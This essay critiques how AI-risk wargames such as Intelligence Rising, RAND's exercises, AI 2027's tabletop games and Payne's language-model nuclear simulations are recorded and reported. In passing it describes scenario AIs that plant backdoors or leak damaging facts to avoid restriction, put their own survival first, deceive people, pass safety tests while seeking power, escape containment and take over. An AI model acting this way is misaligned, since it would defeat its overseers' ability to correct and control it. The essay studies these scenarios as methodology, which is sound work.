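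Many institutes won't have the money or the transcripts for any of this. They can still take ten sentences from the draft report and ask a colleague who wasn't at the game to find the notes that support each one. If the colleague can't find any for a sentence, the authors can delete it or rewrite it as their own opinion. Peer review doesn't necessarily include this check. RAND's reports and the Intelligence Rising article were peer reviewed, but neither team says that its reviewers saw any notes.

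## When reports confirm the organizers' views

Organizers can act honestly and still produce a report that repeats what they already believed, because they choose the questions, tell the notetakers what matters and decide which remarks to include. A colleague who checks every sentence of the report against the notes can still miss a bias that was in the notes from the start.

Suppose the head of the invented institute thinks that governments will shut down data centers too late. Her data collection plan contains the question "What delayed the shutdown?", which assumes a delay. The notetakers watch for hesitation and find it, because five people facing a hard decision almost always hesitate. In one run, a player argues that a shutdown would cut off hospitals and achieve nothing. The notetaker has no box for this argument and enters it under "reasons for delay". Weeks later, the analyst counts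 this objection to the shutdown itself as another example of slowness. The head of the institute could easily have asked instead when the team first discussed a shutdown, when it decided, and what players said for and against it.

Organizers also tend to check disagreement more carefully than agreement. When players say they should have acted sooner, organizers put that in the report, but when a player calls the scenario unrealistic, they wonder whether he understood the rules or knows much about AI. These are fair questions, but they apply equally to the players who agreed. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one favoring each side. Both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing and criticized the other.

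Medical researchers have measured how much expectations can affect a record. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) compared assessors' judgments of the same results in 21 trials, where some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others didn't. On average, those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36 percent, measured as an odds ratio. Nobody has a comparable figure for strategic games, where notetakers usually know what the organizers hope to find and have much more room for interpretation.

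The form that facilitators filled in after games of Intelligence Rising may have had a similar influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name four themes from its list, and all four feature prominently in their results. The designers may have chosen these themes because they had already seen them in early games, so the match doesn't prove that the form created the findings. But facilitators were more likely to remember a theme that the form listed than one they had to add themselves in the free-text account.

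### A pace set faster than the designers expected

When the designers built the first structured version of Intelligence Rising in 2019, they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, the dates they thought were as likely to be too early as too late. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they wanted playing the game to lead players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. The designers also wanted to keep the story close to the present, when the geopolitical situation is still familiar.

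Players who come away thinking that AI might advance quickly have learned what the designers wanted to teach, though the designers say they didn't intend to convince players that the pace of AI progress in the game was accurate.

The designers add that, "to our chagrin", the game's sped-up pace turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates. They cite studies of experts and professional forecasters as evidence that people have underestimated AI progress. These studies are good evidence, but they would be just as strong if nobody had ever played the game. The designers also admit in print that they were wrong in 2019, which counts against the idea that they only look for confirmation.

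A game can get the pace right and still be wrong in other ways. One of the paper's main insights, that governments keep falling behind the companies, depends on the pace as well as on the players. The designers could test this by running some games at their 2019 median. If government teams still reacted too late with several more years in the story, the finding would look much more like a result of the players' choices. If they coped, policymakers would learn that the problem is the pace of events rather than governments being slow by nature.

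### Pushback treated as a misconception

In the preprint of their paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss players' pushback against one company "capturing the future" among misconceptions, though they allow that the pushback may be realistic.

These two descriptions lead to opposite lessons. If the players are mistaken, the game is meant to correct them. If they are realistic, a single company would probably find it harder to dominate the world than the designers think, and the game may need changing. The players' behavior doesn't show which description is right. An organizer who records the pushback as a misconception is relying on a prior belief, but a reader who sees only that label will think the games showed that the players were wrong.

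The designers think that a few companies, and the states that govern them, have far more power over AI than anyone else. In a footnote to the published article, they use this to explain why a game with so few teams can still produce plausible stories, and suggest that adding more actors might make little difference. They also say that a larger game with many more actors would probably be prudent. In a game with about four teams, the facilitator has to stand in for the courts, voters and smaller countries that might obstruct a dominant company, so these actors may enter the record only when a player objects.

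It also matters who objected. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, which the paper describes as generally very interested in AI risk. The players' expertise probably does make the games more realistic, as the paper says, but many of these players will also have read the same books and papers as the designers. Insurance employees, who played two of the games, presumably shared fewer of the designers' assumptions. If they objected more than the AI specialists did, it might be because they knew less about AI or because they knew more about how institutions behave.

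The organizers could record each objection in the player's own words, with the player's background and the facilitator's reply, and print a selection under a neutral heading such as "Objections to the scenario". They could then argue that the players were wrong, and readers could judge the argument.

### How the facilitators' own views changed

The facilitators also report how running 43 games changed their own opinions. Their concern about an AI race has "grown significantly", especially about a direct military conflict. They think a state that is behind may launch a risky attack when a rival is about to deploy the most advanced AI, and they base this on how players behaved in that position.

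Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe three facilitators who helped write the rules, decided whether attacks succeeded, and mostly watched players who were already interested in AI risk. The facilitators then changed their minds because of what they saw. Some of what they learned probably reflected their own beliefs, though not all of it, because the players chose to attack. The games show how people reason once they believe that the winner of the race will dominate everyone else, but not whether real leaders will come to believe this.

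The facilitators describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, yet over the years they became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. People looking only for confirmation would be unlikely to move away from their own preferences like this. However, the change came partly from seeing mostly Western players portray China as safety-minded, which is weak evidence about the real China.

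They also say that facilitating taught them respect for arbitrary factors, which the game represents with a die roll. Because the designers included the die, the game is weaker evidence for this view than the two Cold War cases they cite, in which the decisions of individual Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, probably prevented a nuclear war.

Readers can make most of these criticisms only because the authors disclose the relevant facts. They state that there have been few facilitators, that facilitators recruit new ones through their own professional networks, that the same people designed and led the game, "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and that these people also wrote the paper. Such frankness is rare, and these authors deserve credit for it. But a general warning doesn't help readers decide which findings to discount,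 and the abstract, which is all many people will read, doesn't mention that the facilitators designed the game. The paper would be more useful if it marked each finding as something the authors believed before the first game, came to believe during play, or still disagree about.

### The AI Futures Project's games as argument

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings. Its summary lists wargames among the things that informed the scenario, along with trend extrapolations, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI.

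People can use such games as evidence in an argument, as one online exchange shows. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, people restrict Agent-4, an AI that is working against them. A reader asked why Agent-4 would allow this when it could plant a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of the AI, or leak damaging facts about the people who wanted to restrict it. One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened in "our wargames".

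The author began that sentence by saying that the reason might be "lack of imagination on the part of our players". The author also agreed that the strategies were plausible, doubted that all of them were low-risk for the AI, and called the objection the best the group had received so far. With these caveats, the remark is reasonable in a discussion. But caveats tend to get lost when somebody repeats a claim, and without them the remark is a poor argument that sounds as if the games had proved the reader wrong.

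Even a careful record that something never happened would be weak evidence here. Suppose players who control a misaligned AI would plant a backdoor in 10 percent of the runs where they had a reason to. The chance of seeing no backdoor in 25 such runs is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7 percent, so seeing none would suggest that players rarely choose it. But the AI isn't always misaligned in these games, and people don't always try to restrict it, so players may have a reason to plant a backdoor in far fewer runs. If they had one in only six runs, the chance of seeing no backdoor would be 53 percent, and seeing none would be almost no evidence that players rarely choose it.

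The record also has to be complete. A player might tell only the facilitator about a secret backdoor, and if the game ends before it matters, nobody else may hear of it. So a report that something never happened could also mean that nobody remembers it. And, as the reader pointed out, a superhuman AI might think of things that people don't think of in an afternoon.

The exercise also begins inside the scenario, in April 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. At that point, an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, China has stolen a copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. The project chose this moment because it is the last one in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Starting there makes sense for exploring what might happen next, but the runs can't provide evidence that the world will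 reach this point, because every group of players starts there.

The premise also partly determines some of what happens next. The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with the development of superintelligence and that every run includes cyberattacks. The players begin with an AI that is accelerating AI research and a theft that has already succeeded, so it would be more surprising if either outcome didn't happen. Invasions of Taiwan occur in only some runs, so they reveal more about the players' decisions.

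One player has described two variants of the exercise. In one, an alarmed and competent US government organized an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, it was the Chinese government that was alarmed and competent, and the AIs won easily. Two runs are too few to show that this difference caused the different endings, but they suggest that the ending depends heavily on what the organizers assume at the start. The project evidently varies its assumptions, and publishing the results side by side would be more informative than stating that wargames informed the scenario.

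The scenario was also the starting point for the exercises that informed it. Without a list of the changes the authors made because of a game, for example "players kept doing X, so we rewrote the month of May", readers can't tell whether the games ever contradicted the authors' views.

The AI Futures Project does look for contradiction in other ways. It says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending and that it scrapped a complete draft and started again. It added the hopeful ending afterwards to show how things could go better. The project also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 for changing its authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Few organizers of games pay people to disagree with them, although the project itself decides who has earned the money.

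*Thoughts on AI 2027* disputes the scenario's prediction that the gaps between the leading AI companies will widen, since researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and secrets leak. Someone who is apparently one of the scenario's authors replied that "our wargames" don't lump the companies together. But this person had also come to see the race as closer over the previous six months, and was now less confident in this part of the scenario, while still considering it a reasonable guess. They didn't attribute this change of mind to the games.

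### Millennium Challenge 2002: two accounts of one game

Organizers and players can also disagree about what the record shows. In summer 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a large exercise that tested new ways of fighting with live troops and computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. Early on, his force sank much of the American fleet in the simulation, and the controllers restored the ships so the exercise could continue.

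Van Riper said afterwards that the controllers had then restricted his choices until an American victory was certain, and he objected to any claim that the exercise had validated the new concepts. Senior officers at the command denied fixing the result. They said his force had been free in some parts of the exercise and constrained in others so that the planned experiments and training could take place. According to Micah Zenko's history *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the command conceded in its final report, which the public didn't see for years, that the constraints had grown until the end state was scripted.

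Both sides agreed that there were constraints, but disagreed about what anyone could claim afterwards. Restoring the ships was defensible, because thousands of troops had come to train and couldn't go home after a simulated missile attack. But a phase that restricts the opponent's moves can't show that a concept works against an opponent who can choose freely. A log of every intervention, with the time, the forbidden move and the reason, would have let readers separate the free phases from the scripted ones. Printing Van Riper's objections beside the findings would have helped them see which findings to check.

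The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale in an AI game. If the US team finds a way to contain the AI in turn 1, the facilitator may still rule that the AI escapes, because the organizers have prepared a second turn. The report shouldn't then say that containment failed.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Nobody seems to have tested remedies for this kind of bias in strategic games. The evidence for them comes mostly from medicine and psychology, so organizers have a reason to try them but can't know from it how much they will help.

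Before the first run, each organizer can write down what they expect to happen and how likely they think it is, then give the dated list to somebody outside the project. One entry might be "The US team orders a shutdown in turn 2: 80 percent". The report then compares these predictions with what happened. If every organizer was 95 percent sure of a result, readers will know that the game mostly illustrated what the organizers already believed.

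Large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease found benefits less often once researchers had to make such a commitment by registering their main outcome in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) report that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published after. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Predictions could also bias a game, because a facilitator who has predicted an 80 percent chance of a shutdown may steer toward one. If there are enough staff, the facilitator shouldn't make predictions or see them.

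**An outside analyst** who had no part in the design reads the raw notes and is free to publish a different conclusion. The trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected suggest that it helps if the analyst doesn't know what the organizers expect. The institute could remove its predictions and the head's opinions from the files before handing them over. But an outsider can't recover what the notetakers never wrote down, so the analyst should see the data collection plan before play and be able to object to questions like "What delayed the shutdown?"

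In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with two kinds of instruction. Asking people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had come out on the other side removed most of the bias, while telling them to be as objective as possible didn't help. People reporting on a game could likewise ask, for each remark they rely on, whether they would have believed the player if he had said the opposite. The AI Futures Project could also search its notes for contrary cases, in which AI players secretly prepared for people's attempts to restrict them.

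A report can include a dissent section, where players or staff who disagree with a finding write their own paragraph, printed without editing. There is little evidence about whether this changes what readers believe, and the dissent can easily get lost. In October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed other US agencies' judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The classified estimate gave the bureau's reasons at length, but the public version left them out. A dissent therefore needs to be next to the finding it disputes, with a short form in the summary.

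Organizers can send players the draft report and ask which sentences they wouldn't sign. This takes little effort and catches misquotations. Researchers who do interviews have long used the method, but David Thomas's literature review, *Feedback from Research Participants* (2017), found little evidence that it makes results more credible. Participants often don't reply, and those who do may mostly be people who liked the project. They may also want to remove a remark that now embarrasses them, which would make the report less accurate. Organizers should therefore keep the original notes and add a player's correction as a separate statement. They should also report how many players replied and how many objected, since "players reviewed the draft" could mean that only two of fifty answered.

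## Reporting outcomes across many runs

An organizer who has run a game several times can report how often something happened. An outcome tally still depends on someone's decision about what to count, though it looks more objective than a theme or a quotation.

Suppose that, of the invented institute's four groups, the first orders every commercial data center in the affected states offline, the second orders only one company's sites offline, the third threatens to close data centers but never does, and the fourth runs out of time. If only the first group's order counts as a shutdown, the result is one in four. Counting the second group's order makes it two in four, and counting the third group's threat makes it three in four. If the institute also drops the unfinished run, it can report three out of three. Each figure is accurate under some definition, and an institute that picks its definition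 after play will be tempted to choose the one that gives the most interesting figure.

The remedy is to define a shutdown in writing before the first run, for example as "the US team hands in an order that takes at least half of the data centers in the affected states offline before the end of turn 2". Under that definition, if one company owns fewer than half of the sites, the institute has one shutdown in three completed runs, plus one run that ended without a decision.

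### What belongs next to the count

Readers also need to know which runs the organizers left out. The designers of Intelligence Rising added a "policy tree" in 2023 to reflect newer research on governing advanced AI, and they excluded every game that used it from their analysis of 43 games. The exclusion was sensible because the policy tree made it a different game, and the team disclosed it openly. But the paper doesn't give the number of excluded games or their outcomes. Governments would want to know if players who had the policy tree behaved more cautiously.

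Changes between runs can make the runs depend on each other. Smith and colleagues drew on earlier runs when they made small changes to Robot Insurgency. This is good practice in a game that explores a new problem, but it makes counting outcomes harder. If the first group argues about shutdown switches and the organizers then mention switches in the second group's briefing, the second group's interest in them is partly due to the first group's argument.

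Shared players and facilitators have a similar effect. Someone who plays twice may bring a plan from the first run to the second, and a facilitator who has seen one group fail may describe the danger more vividly to the next. Games between AI models have the same problem. The 95 percent figure for nuclear use in the headline of Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* comes from repeated games between the same three models.

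When organizers vary the scenario on purpose, a table with one row per scenario is better than a single total. For a 2023 study of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, played the war 24 times under different assumptions and sorted the outcomes by scenario. Most of the invasions failed, but China won when Taiwan had to fight alone. A single success rate for all 24 runs would have depended heavily on how often the researchers chose to play each scenario.

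The institute could easily mistake an effect of its mix of runs for a finding about governments. Suppose groups that know who the attacker is order a shutdown a quarter of the time, and groups that don't know order one three quarters of the time. If four groups know and eight don't, the institute would expect seven shutdowns in 12 runs. If eight know and four don't, it would expect five. The players behave the same way in both cases, but the first could lead to a headline that most governments shut down AI, and the second to a headline that most don't.

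### Did no team ever delay?

No team in Intelligence Rising chose to delay deploying the game's most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in "almost all" games. People who worry about loss of control will be tempted to cite this result, so it matters how much it can show.

The same arithmetic applies here as to the missing backdoors in the AI Futures exercise. If a delay happened in 10 percent of games of this kind, the chance of seeing none in 43 games would be about 1 percent, so a true rate of 10 percent is hard to reconcile with the result. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance would be about 11 percent, so the result is compatible with that rate.

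If no delay occurs in *n* independent games, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the true rate of delay is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that rate, the chance of seeing no delay in *n* games is exactly 5 percent. For 43 games the limit is 6.7 percent, so zero delays are compatible with a true rate of up to about one game in 15. Dividing 3 by the number of games, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.

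The "true rate" here is the share of games that would have a delay if the same people kept running the same game indefinitely with similar players. It isn't an estimate of how often real companies would delay.

The limit also holds only if the count of zero is right. For an outsider who accepts only the 17 games with a form, the upper limit is about 16 percent. Including the client reports gives at most about 28 games with some written record, and a limit of 10 percent. The results of the rest depend on memory, and a single forgotten delay would raise the limit for all 43 games from 7 to about 11 percent.

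It's also unclear how many chances to delay the zero is out of. Some games ended before anyone had built the most advanced AI, because one side had already gained a decisive advantage, though the researchers say this was infrequent. In many others, more than one team built it on the final turn, and each of them could have waited. So the number of chances might be lower than 43 if counted by game, or higher if counted by team. This makes only a modest difference to the limit, which would be about 10 percent instead of 7 if only 30 games gave players a real choice.

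A larger problem is that the definition includes the motive. A team that waited because of a treaty, or because it feared a rival's attack, might not count as delaying "because of imminent safety concerns". A few games did include agreements to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, although usually at least one party secretly broke them. Shortening the result to "no team ever delayed" would therefore overstate what the designers claim.

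The calculation also treats the 43 games as independent, like coin tosses, but they were run by only three facilitators, who regularly compared notes. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in each village, because neighbors tend to give similar answers. They correct for this by dividing the number of interviews by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. *m* is the number of interviews per village, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a village are, from 0 if neighbors are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they always agree.

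If each facilitator's games form a cluster of about 14, even a modest ρ of 0.1 reduces the 43 games to the equivalent of about 18, and the upper limit rises to 15 percent. If ρ were 1, the games would be equivalent to three observations, however many each facilitator ran, and the upper limit would be 63 percent. Nobody can estimate ρ from these games, because every game had the same result. The formula is also crude for so few facilitators, and it doesn't account for what the three learned from each other.

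Facilitators could influence this decision by how they worded it. "Your rival is one turn behind you. Do you still want to wait?" would probably produce fewer delays than "Your safety tests have failed. Do you want to wait?" The team could test this by agreeing on two wordings and choosing between them at random before each game. If players still never delayed, the result would be stronger evidence about the players, because the wording would be a less likely explanation.

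Under all but the most extreme assumption about the facilitators, the evidence still supports the claim that players like these rarely delay, but not that they never do. The weaker claim is nearly as worrying in a debate about companies racing to build dangerous AI, and one cautious team in the next game wouldn't refute it.

### Four out of four

The opposite case is an outcome that occurs every time. In all four of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players wanted to shut down potentially infected machines. If only half of all such groups wanted this, four out of four would still happen one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time. That chance falls to 5 percent when the true rate is 0.05^(1/4), or about 47 percent, so four out of four is compatible with a true rate slightly below one half. If a finding came up in all ten runs of the virus scenario that Shenk and colleagues describe, this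 lower limit would be 74 percent.

This is a little unfair to RAND. Its groups ranged from senior officials to mostly junior analysts, and agreement among such different groups is more persuasive than agreement among four similar ones. The formula can't account for this variety, or for the fact that the script had already put a shutdown on the agenda, which makes the agreement less impressive.

RAND's wording also leaves open what counts as agreement within an exercise. "In all exercises" could mean that in each one the whole group argued about a topic for 20 minutes, or that one person mentioned it and the discussion moved on. Anyone tallying groups should therefore report how many people in a group had to support an idea for the group to count.

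### Words in place of numbers

Most tallies in AI game reports aren't numbers at all. The Intelligence Rising paper describes how often things happened like this:

| What happened | How often, in the paper's words |
|---|---|
| States raced by backing companies | "observed in most games" |
| States raced each other directly | "a large minority of games" |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | "quite a few games" |
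| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for the chips | "around a third of the most recent games" |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | "a few games" |

Readers can't tell whether "quite a few" is more or less than "a large minority". If a paper reports nuclear war in "a few" of 43 games, that might mean two games or five, which is 5 percent or 12 percent.

The only approximate figure, "around a third of the most recent games", is given without the total number of games. If China seized the factories in three of nine recent games, for example, the result would be compatible with true rates from about 7 to 70 percent (a two-sided interval). Chips had also become more important in the game over time, and the designers had added a rule for modeling computing power at a player's request, so a change in the rules may have contributed to the result.

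Reports can omit a finding's conditions as well as its numbers. According to the team's table of recurring features, a race between companies "almost always" develops "when all research is made public". Axios quoted the developers as saying only that such a race "generally emerges". Without the condition, readers will assume that the statement covers all 43 games, including those in which companies did much of their research in secret. Companies might race even harder in secret, but the finding in the table doesn't cover that case.

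Smith and colleagues give the number of exercises for some findings but use "many participants" for others. There were 50 participants, so "many" could be 10 or 40. In their opening summary, they write that many participants wanted "secure communications and backup systems". In the detailed part of the report, they record the request for secure communications in just one exercise, and no exercise had more than 14 players. Both statements can be accurate if most of the "many" were thinking of backups. But an official who reads only the summary will probably think the request for secure communications was widespread.

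Concerns about security and civil rights came up in "two exercises involving backcasting", a step that RAND includes in only some runs of its exercises, but it is also unclear how many of the four groups did it. If exactly two did, the concerns came up every time players had a good reason to raise them, which would be a reason to consult civil rights lawyers before designing any shutdown switch. If all four did, the concerns came up half the time.

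If facilitators remember only that something happened "often", reporting this as "60 percent" would make the report worse, because the precision is invented. But where organizers have records for some runs, they can count those and say that the count covers only them. The Intelligence Rising team could have written "in 6 of the 17 games with a form" (an invented figure) and reported its general impressions of the other games separately.

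### When organizers decline to count

Some organizers choose not to produce statistics from their games. The CSIS Project on Nuclear Issues ran eight tabletop exercises with nearly 150 people to study whether technologies that help governments see what an opponent's forces are doing could provoke that opponent if used in a crisis. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* states that the researchers did not design the exercises to produce "replicable, quantifiable data results". They wanted to inform discussion and let players and observers learn from the experience. They write that the series offers a better understanding of how people make decisions in nuclear crises, rather than concrete facts.

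This restraint is reasonable because the two scenarios differed in several ways. One was an early crisis with China, a near equal of the United States, and the other was a crisis with North Korea, a much weaker opponent, after fighting had begun. If players were more cautious in one, the cause could have been which country the opponent was, how strong it was or how far the crisis had gone. Differences among the players, who ranged from senior policy experts to young researchers and operators, are another possible cause.

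Eight runs are also too few to compare two scenarios. Suppose that CSIS played each scenario four times, and that players used a risky technology in three runs of the first and one run of the second. If the scenario made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still come up almost half the time, because it occurs in 34 of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight runs include the technology. Only a split of four to none would be unlikely, with a probability of about 3 percent.

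Researchers who decline to calculate percentages can still report plain counts. CSIS concluded, for example, that people already anxious about escalation may make a crisis more dangerous, which its researchers hadn't fully anticipated. It would help to know whether they saw this in two exercises or in all eight. Readers could then judge how much weight to give the conclusion, without treating the exercises as an experiment.

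The AI Futures Project reports what happens in most or all runs of its exercise, but it doesn't appear to have published a table of outcomes or the number of runs. Such a table would need careful design, because the player in charge of the AI draws the AI's goals at random, and only some of the possible goals are hostile to people.

Suppose the project reported that the AI took over in 12 of 30 runs. If the AI's goals were hostile in 15 runs, including those 12, players kept control of a hostile AI in only 3 of 15 runs. If its goals were hostile in all 30, they kept control in 18 of 30. The total is the same in both cases, and it depends partly on how often the designers' rules produce a hostile AI. A table with a row for each kind of goal would separate the designers' assumptions from the players' results.

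### Runs that nobody has reported

The published reports in the "Day After" series cover only a small part of the "hundreds" of simulations that RAND says it has run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, covers six runs of a scenario in which China announces a huge effort to build AGI. The Robot Insurgency, virus and Societal Warfare reports bring the total to 27. If "hundreds" means at least 200, these four reports cover fewer than one run in seven.

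The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret because RAND's page doesn't define a simulation or give a period. Girven gave more exact numbers when he introduced the first report, citing 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year and more than 1,400 player hours. These numbers are consistent, since two-hour runs would have had about 13 players each, and RAND's format calls for ten to 16. Reaching at least 200 runs would have required a much faster pace afterwards, which is possible with such a short exercise, or RAND may count other kinds of events as simulations.

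RAND probably has ordinary reasons for not having reported the other runs. Writing a report takes longer than running a two-hour exercise, and some scenarios may have had too few runs so far. Girven promised reports on more scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and eventually a synthesis. Nothing suggests that RAND is hiding inconvenient results. But unreported runs can mislead readers even if everyone is honest, because organizers write first about the games in which something clear happened.

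An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A research group plays nine scenarios six times each and records ten yes-or-no outcomes per scenario, such as whether players ordered a shutdown or called Beijing. If each outcome in each run is as random as a coin toss, the chance that all six runs agree on any one outcome is 2 in 64, or about 3 percent. Across all 90 outcomes, almost three will be unanimous on average, and the chance of at least one is 94 percent. If the group then reports that "all six teams called Beijing" in one scenario, the statement will be true but will reflect only chance.

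Some unanimous results reflect real agreement among players, but a reader who sees only the published scenario can't tell these from the lucky ones. It would help to know how many scenarios the group played and how many outcomes it tracked. It would help more to play the same scenario six more times with new teams and count only the outcome that had been unanimous. If the first result was luck and each team was as likely to call Beijing as not, all six new teams would call only one time in 64.

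RAND is in a good position to report outcomes across many runs. Smith and colleagues say they will look for trends once they have "a sufficiently large number of runs" of a single scenario, but they do not say how many that is. If 200 runs were spread evenly over nine scenarios, each would have about 22. For something that half of all groups do, the share seen in 22 runs would usually be within about 20 percentage points of the true rate. This is too imprecise to compare two similar policies, but precise enough to distinguish what players nearly always do from what they do half the time. Combining the runs would require RAND to have kept the scenario stable, or at least recorded which version each group played.

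## Dramatic moments, first-person accounts and headlines

Few people outside a game see a tally of its runs. They are more likely to hear about one run that a player or journalist chose to write about because it was remarkable.

Suppose that in each run of the invented shutdown game there is a 10 percent chance that the AI talks the president into handing over control of the power grid. Over 20 runs, the institute has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing this at least once, so it will probably have the story to tell at its next conference. If the chance were 50 percent per run, the institute would almost certainly have the same story, so an audience that hears it learns very little about which rate is correct. The story would be much better evidence if an observer had decided beforehand to attend only run 7 and the event had then happened in that run, because that is five times as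 likely at the 50 percent rate as at the 10 percent rate.

Organizers can decide after the games which events were remarkable. If ten astonishing events each have a 2 percent chance per run, a series of 20 runs will contain about four of them on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 2 percent. A talk built from those four moments could be accurate and still leave the audience with a badly wrong idea of a typical run. The organizers could add "this happened once in 20 runs" to each story, or describe a randomly chosen run alongside the most dramatic one.

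### One run, told from inside

Adler describes a game played in a conference room by about a dozen people, whose roles included the US president and the chief of staff. One man played the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. The pace of AI progress came from the *AI 2027* forecast, and a dice roll determined his character's starting values. The result was bad for humanity. His AI wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

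These starting conditions aren't evidence about real AI, but playing the role could still teach Adler how the situation looks to someone with those goals, such as whom he would try to deceive first and what he would have to fear. He notes that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

According to the essay's title, the simulation changed how Adler thinks about AI risk. It can hardly have convinced him of the game's main premise, that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, because he writes that he already believed this. The version he posted on the forum LessWrong ends soon after the dice roll and directs readers to his newsletter for the lessons. That is a normal way to find subscribers, but people who read only that version will mostly remember a rogue AI and an unlucky roll.

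Another player has written about the two runs with opposite endings, in which first an American and then a Chinese government took the danger seriously. The player's plausible explanation is that the United States has more computing power and influence, so when it proposed a pause, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future benefits. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American side that didn't care about the risk. But another participant thought the Chinese team could have played more aggressively, so the second run might have ended differently with someone else playing China.

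The exercise had a non-attribution rule, so the player doesn't reveal their role or who else took part. Readers therefore can't tell whether the account of the AIs' easy victory comes from the person who played the AIs or from someone who lost to them.

In the second run, the AI passed the companies' safety tests because they looked for blatant misbehavior, while the AI sought power within certain ethical limits. The player thinks there are hardly any good tests for power-seeking, which testing teams at real companies could confirm or deny.

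At another point in that run, missiles destroyed data centers, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. This effect doesn't depend on who is playing. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 24 months of production, one more month adds about 4 percent, but if an attack destroys three quarters of that stock, one more month adds about 17 percent.

The player also reports that the AIs gained power early by persuading people, but doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the game. In a tabletop exercise, an AI is as persuasive as the other players and the facilitator allow. Someone playing a minister may follow the AI's advice because doing so makes a better story.

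### What Payne's 95 percent counts

The most widely reported figure from any recent game of this kind comes from games without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games.

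Each turn, both models assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move. Then each announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. The models see 30 possible actions described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne also gave each action a number, which the models don't see. Action 125 is announcing that the state is considering nuclear weapons, 450 is striking a military target with one, and 1000 is starting a full strategic nuclear war.

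Payne's results, converted from percentages into counts, look like this:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear threat or signal (125 or above) | 21 of 21 games |
| Both sides did | 20 of 21 games |
| At least one side made a move at 450 or above | 20 of 21 games |
| Individual players who made a move at 450 or above | 32 of 42 players |
| At least one side made a move at 850 or above | 16 of 21 games |
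| A move reached 1000 | 3 times, once by choice |

The 95 percent in most headlines is the third row, the share of games in which either side made such a move at least once. The share of players who did so is 76 percent. If two players each had a 76 percent chance, independently of each other, at least one of them would do it in 94 percent of games. The headline figure, like the story of the power grid, is about something that happened at least once.

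The share is far smaller when counted by decision. Payne's appendix lists 28 moves at 450 or above made before a game's last turn, and the whole tournament had about 650 moves. Even if both players had ended every game with a nuclear strike, only about one move in ten would have been at 450 or above.

The definition also includes threats, so a game could count toward the 95 percent without a detonation. Payne labels everything from 450 upward as actual use of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. But the options at 850 and 950 are threats, in which a state aims at major cities or prepares a last warning. In one game, a copy of Claude chose the threat at 850 and explained that this stayed "below actual nuclear use".

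Some moves were also accidents. At 125 and above, the software has a 5 to 15 percent chance of pushing an action one to three options higher, to imitate technical failures and misunderstandings. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, after choosing 950 and 725, both times because of such an accident. Payne's table for the individual models includes these two cases, so accidents may also have pushed some moves past 450.

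Neither point is likely to reduce the 95 percent figure much, because the models often ordered nuclear strikes outright. Payne has published his code and results, so anyone can check the count. Most organizers of AI games don't make that possible.

### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's simulation, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory wins the game. Threats to destroy cities have their full effect on territory only after either side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gives players a reason to use one. The models may not have known these rules, but they saw the results of every turn.

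Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and suggests that training or concern about reputation might explain it. The scoring probably contributed, because a model that conceded while its opponent attacked would have lost even more territory.

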